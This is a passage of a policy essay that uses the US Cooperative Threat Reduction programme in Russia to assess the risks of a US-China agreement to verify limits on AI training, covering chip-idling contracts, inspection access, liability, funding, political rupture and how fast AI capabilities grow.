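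| Asset worth more in use | Russia could burn the fuel in paid launches | Yes, more strongly | Higher |
| Denied access | Secret sites, and no matching right to lose | Secrets remain, but duties are mutual | Unknown |
| Liability | American firms handled dangerous materials in Russia | Only partly | Unknown |
| Changing ministries | Russia kept reorganising its government | Less so | Lower |
| Political rupture | Work depended on a rival's continuing consent | Yes | Higher |

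### Paying for equipment that nobody sells yet

In CTR's first two years, officials had to transfer money from parts of the Pentagon that got nothing in return, and much of their authority to do so lapsed. A government could require data-centre owners to install and maintain AI verification equipment as a condition of operating. The owners might be just as unwilling as the armed services were, but their legal duty would not lapse at the end of a fiscal year as the transfer authority did.

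Public money is less certain. Baker thought in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, though this could change. The inspectorate and the neutral data centre would need money from both governments, and each might wait for the other to pay. An American president would also depend on Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and an analyst told CNA that this had made it harder for Trump to deliver what he had promised. The funding risk still looks lower than under CTR, because much of the equipment would sit in buildings whose owners can afford it.

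The lack of suppliers is a more serious problem. CTR spent quickly when officials could order a familiar product, such as a kit for a railcar. The network devices that might monitor a data centre exist only as designs and simulations. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers" working on the technology.

Both governments would also have to trust the device's maker, and they already distrust each other's ordinary AI products. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Both governments will worry more about a foreign device attached to their largest data centres than about a chatbot.

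At Shchuch'ye, the jointly approved list of builders shrank until only one bidder was left, and it could ask for more than four times the budget. AI verification might have as few approved contractors from the start.

### Who promises what

Russia never promised to deliver its missile fuel, because the Russian and US governments had written the agreement as an offer of help. An agreement to limit AI training would consist mainly of obligations, so it is unlikely to leave out one that important.

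Smaller gaps could also arise if governments promise "transparency" but leave the equipment, dates and data to a later protocol, as they did at Mayak. Diplomats working on military AI have already faced a similar problem. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has endorsed his proposals or those of his American counterpart.

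Governments that sign an AI verification agreement would depend on others to do most of the work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists the laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies that would carry it out, each with its own secrets and incentives. At Krasnoyarsk, the ministry that owned the fuel was not the body responsible for the project. To avoid repeating that mistake, each government would have to pass laws that bind its own companies.

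### A contract for idle chips

In explaining why disarmament is harder in AI, an article on the website Lawfare points out that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the savings on housing or schools. A country that switches off a chip gives up profitable civilian work the chip could have done. In this respect, the chip is more like the missile fuel at Krasnoyarsk, which was worth more to Russia in use than destroyed.

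Suppose the United States and China each agree to keep 10,000 H100 chips switched off. Each set of chips costs about $310 million at 2025 prices. On the assumption that the chips would otherwise work for four years, their owner loses nearly $80 million of their value each year, not counting lost profit.

The contract would first have to list every chip by its identifier, location and owner. The owner would have to accept the duty directly or be bound to it by national law, and the duty would have to pass to any buyer of the chips. Russia's Ministry of Defence, which sold the fuel, had not accepted such a duty.

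The agreement would also have to define "off" and specify how inspectors may check it. Running a chip overnight leaves no visible trace, whereas a fuel tank stays empty once its fuel is gone. Inspectors would therefore need seals, power readings or continuous monitoring, as well as the right to visit at short notice.

Some agreements might restrict what chips are used for, or who uses them, instead of switching them off. The contract would then have to cover remote customers, because an inspector can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

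A fine would deter a breach only if it exceeded the owner's gain divided by the chance of getting caught. For a gain of $80 million a year, the fine would have to be about $90 million if inspectors caught nine breaches in ten, and $800 million if they caught one in ten. Even the larger fine would not deter a government that expected the chips to give it a decisive lead.

The contract could instead let the other side switch on the same number of its own chips. This is a more credible remedy than cutting off aid was under CTR, but it would also end the restraint both sides wanted.

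Making compliance profitable would be better. The owner could have a right to move idle chips into a monitored data centre and sell permitted computing there, such as running existing models for customers. The uranium purchase similarly let Russia earn money by diluting its stocks. An owner who changed plans would have to give notice, which Russia failed to do at Krasnoyarsk.

Unlike missile fuel, chips lose strategic value as better ones appear, as Trump's remark about Blackwell suggests. The owner of a five-year-old chip will therefore have less reason to cheat, so the strictest terms of such a contract need not last for ever.

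### Access and liability

Reciprocity should make governments less likely to refuse access to inspectors, but AI data centres create a difficulty that missile bases did not. Daley notes that the same group of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who asks how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

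Daley argues that better monitoring can make this worse. An inspected government fears what a rival could infer from its data, perhaps years later with stronger AI, so it shares less data. The rival is then less certain of compliance and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires even more intrusive monitoring.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

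Baker is more optimistic. Nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. If engineers develop a secure way to check chips, he expects the remaining secrecy concerns to be no worse than the ones that states have already accepted. Daley answers that nobody has shown that monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when a hostile state is looking for them. The risk of denied access is unknown until someone tests this.

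It is also hard to judge how much of a problem liability would be for AI verification. CTR contractors worked with rocket fuel, plutonium and nerve agent, and feared lawsuits in Russian courts. A monitoring device is unlikely to poison anyone, but if it disabled the 10,000 chips in the earlier example for a day, the owner would lose a little over $200,000 worth of the chips' working life.

The theft of an AI model through the device could cost far more, and a court might struggle to establish whether the device was to blame. Each government could compensate its own companies up to a fixed limit, which would keep most claims out of foreign courts. The two sides should agree on this early, since liability disputes delayed threat-reduction work for years.

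### Ministries and political rupture

Russia kept reorganising its ministries while CTR was trying to work with them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is in such upheaval, so the risk is lower, but agencies can still disagree. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading talks with China, complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips. HeadTopics' aggregated article *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* attributes this to the Associated Press. An AI agreement would need both the Commerce Department's records of chip exports and the Treasury's diplomacy.

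A political break is the greater danger. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. These obstacles have little to do with whether the treaty's inspections worked.

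A change of president can have the same effect, as it did with the Iran nuclear deal. The deal took effect in 2016, with extensive inspections, and the United States left in 2018. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) writes that the first Trump administration called the inspections inadequate, while the deal's supporters disputed this.

Presidents Trump and Xi were on friendly terms in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they had met three times that year and expected to meet again in December. But their countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and China had threatened countermeasures over the new chip controls. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little assurance for an inspection system that might need to last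 for decades.

The risk of rupture is higher than under CTR, partly because the United States and China trade much more than the United States and Russia did and have more ways to retaliate. A rupture would also do more harm, because an AI inspectorate would quickly lose track of what the other side's chips were doing.

### What thirty months could mean

Between December 1991 and June 1994, the Defense Department paid out about 5 percent of the money it planned to spend on CTR. AI models would change a great deal during a similar 30-month delay, whereas the missiles awaiting American equipment changed very little.

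METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Several recent estimates suggest that time horizons double about every four months. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives "roughly every four months", and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four to four and a half months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires success 80 percent of the time.

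At one doubling every four months, 30 months allows 7.5 doublings, or about a 180-fold increase. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as METR's January 2026 estimates show.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | About 20-fold |
| 4 months | The recent estimates above | About 180-fold |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 1,200-fold |

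A 180-fold increase would take a model from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. It would not make the model 180 times as dangerous or useful.

The trend may not last that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear whether the latest models still follow the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. An agreement that limited training might also slow the trend, but only once the agreement was working.

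Extending the same arithmetic to the five years of preparation that Harack and colleagues discuss gives a 33,000-fold increase. That figure is alarming, but its size is an equally good reason to distrust the arithmetic. Even with a 20-fold increase, better training methods could make a compute limit that seemed safe at the start of negotiations far too high by the time inspectors arrived. Daley adds that models can also gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, with no new training run to detect.

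Scher and colleagues similarly warn that advances in AI could weaken their own proposal, though they believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. INF inspectors started work less than seven months after the treaty was signed. If AI verification began as quickly, time horizons would grow only about threefold in the meantime, assuming they double every four months. Governments might start simple inspections of declared data centres almost as quickly, but not inspections that rely on equipment engineers have yet to build.

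### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

McNamara describes critics who see nuclear comparisons as a distraction from creating new rules for AI. AI does differ from nuclear weapons in that its techniques are often easy to copy once developed, and it has uses throughout society, while nuclear weapons are confined to the military. Governments also founded the IAEA after the world had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI would pose a comparable threat.

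Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, but a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. The American and Chinese governments both talk as if the race matters more than restraint. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that in September Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not. An analyst says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

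Daley nevertheless uses the nuclear record, and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from arms control how to weigh secrecy against evidence, even if they can't learn from it whether rivals will want an agreement. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy similarly considers the superpowers' joint work on inspection methods "not completely analogous" but instructive. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues more narrowly that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, would fail without a way to check commitments.

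The critics are right that nuclear history cannot show that the United States and China will agree to limit AI. The CTR comparison depends much less on whether AI resembles a bomb. It concerns problems that arise when owners find a better use for something, one side distrusts a supplier, or officials build before they have a commitment. Those problems could occur with almost any technology that a government monitors on a rival's territory. The comparison is weakest where it depends on Russia's poverty, so the risks involving money and ministries look lower for AI.

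### Preparing before a treaty

Governments could act on several of these risks before they agree on any limit. Both sides could commit several years of funding for the inspectorate and the shared buildings, and pay their share of the neutral data centre into a joint account before construction starts. CTR's spending rose once the programme had its own money, though there were other reasons too. Officials could release the money in stages, as each test succeeds and each site becomes available, to avoid another Krasnoyarsk.

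Joint trials would help with both suppliers and access. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley cites this as evidence that technical work can start before governments agree. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, though, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Companies and independent scientists would test what a system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what it leaks. He also wants them to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, so that opponents find it harder to keep inventing objections.

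*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that verification research may be suitable for cooperation between countries that distrust each other. Some of the necessary contacts exist. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that American national laboratories, including Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center, play a key role in talks with Chinese experts. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing models could lead to one on testing monitoring equipment.

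RAND warns that sharing AI safety techniques could help Chinese organisations develop AI faster. A device that records network traffic seems less risky to share than a method for making models more reliable, and trials could use older chips and mock training runs. The United States would still have to decide which parts of the equipment Chinese engineers could examine.

The two governments could approve suppliers during the trials, while there is still time to reject one. They would need several suppliers for each important part, and a rule that any objection must give a technical reason by a fixed date. Each side could pick finished devices at random and take them apart. Wasil and colleagues warn that bodies that depend on consensus can become gridlocked, and a two-country agreement gives each party an effective veto unless the text limits it.

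The first agreement need not cover everything. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's nuclear inspections began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI inspectorate could start by counting chips at declared data centres and add other checks as the equipment for them passed its trials.

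Any AI verification agreement should state who must install each device, who must hand over which records, by what date, and what happens if they refuse. Daley suggests penalties that start with tougher inspections and go as far as suspending access to each other's markets. Each government should be able to impose these penalties itself, because the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate depend on the UN Security Council and member states for enforcement. Wasil describes how Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter action over Syria's chemical weapons.

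Inspection deadlines for AI would have to be much shorter than CTR's. In the Krasnoyarsk project, the Americans had to give 30 days' notice of an inspection. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about three days, and the developer could copy the finished model long before an inspector arrived.
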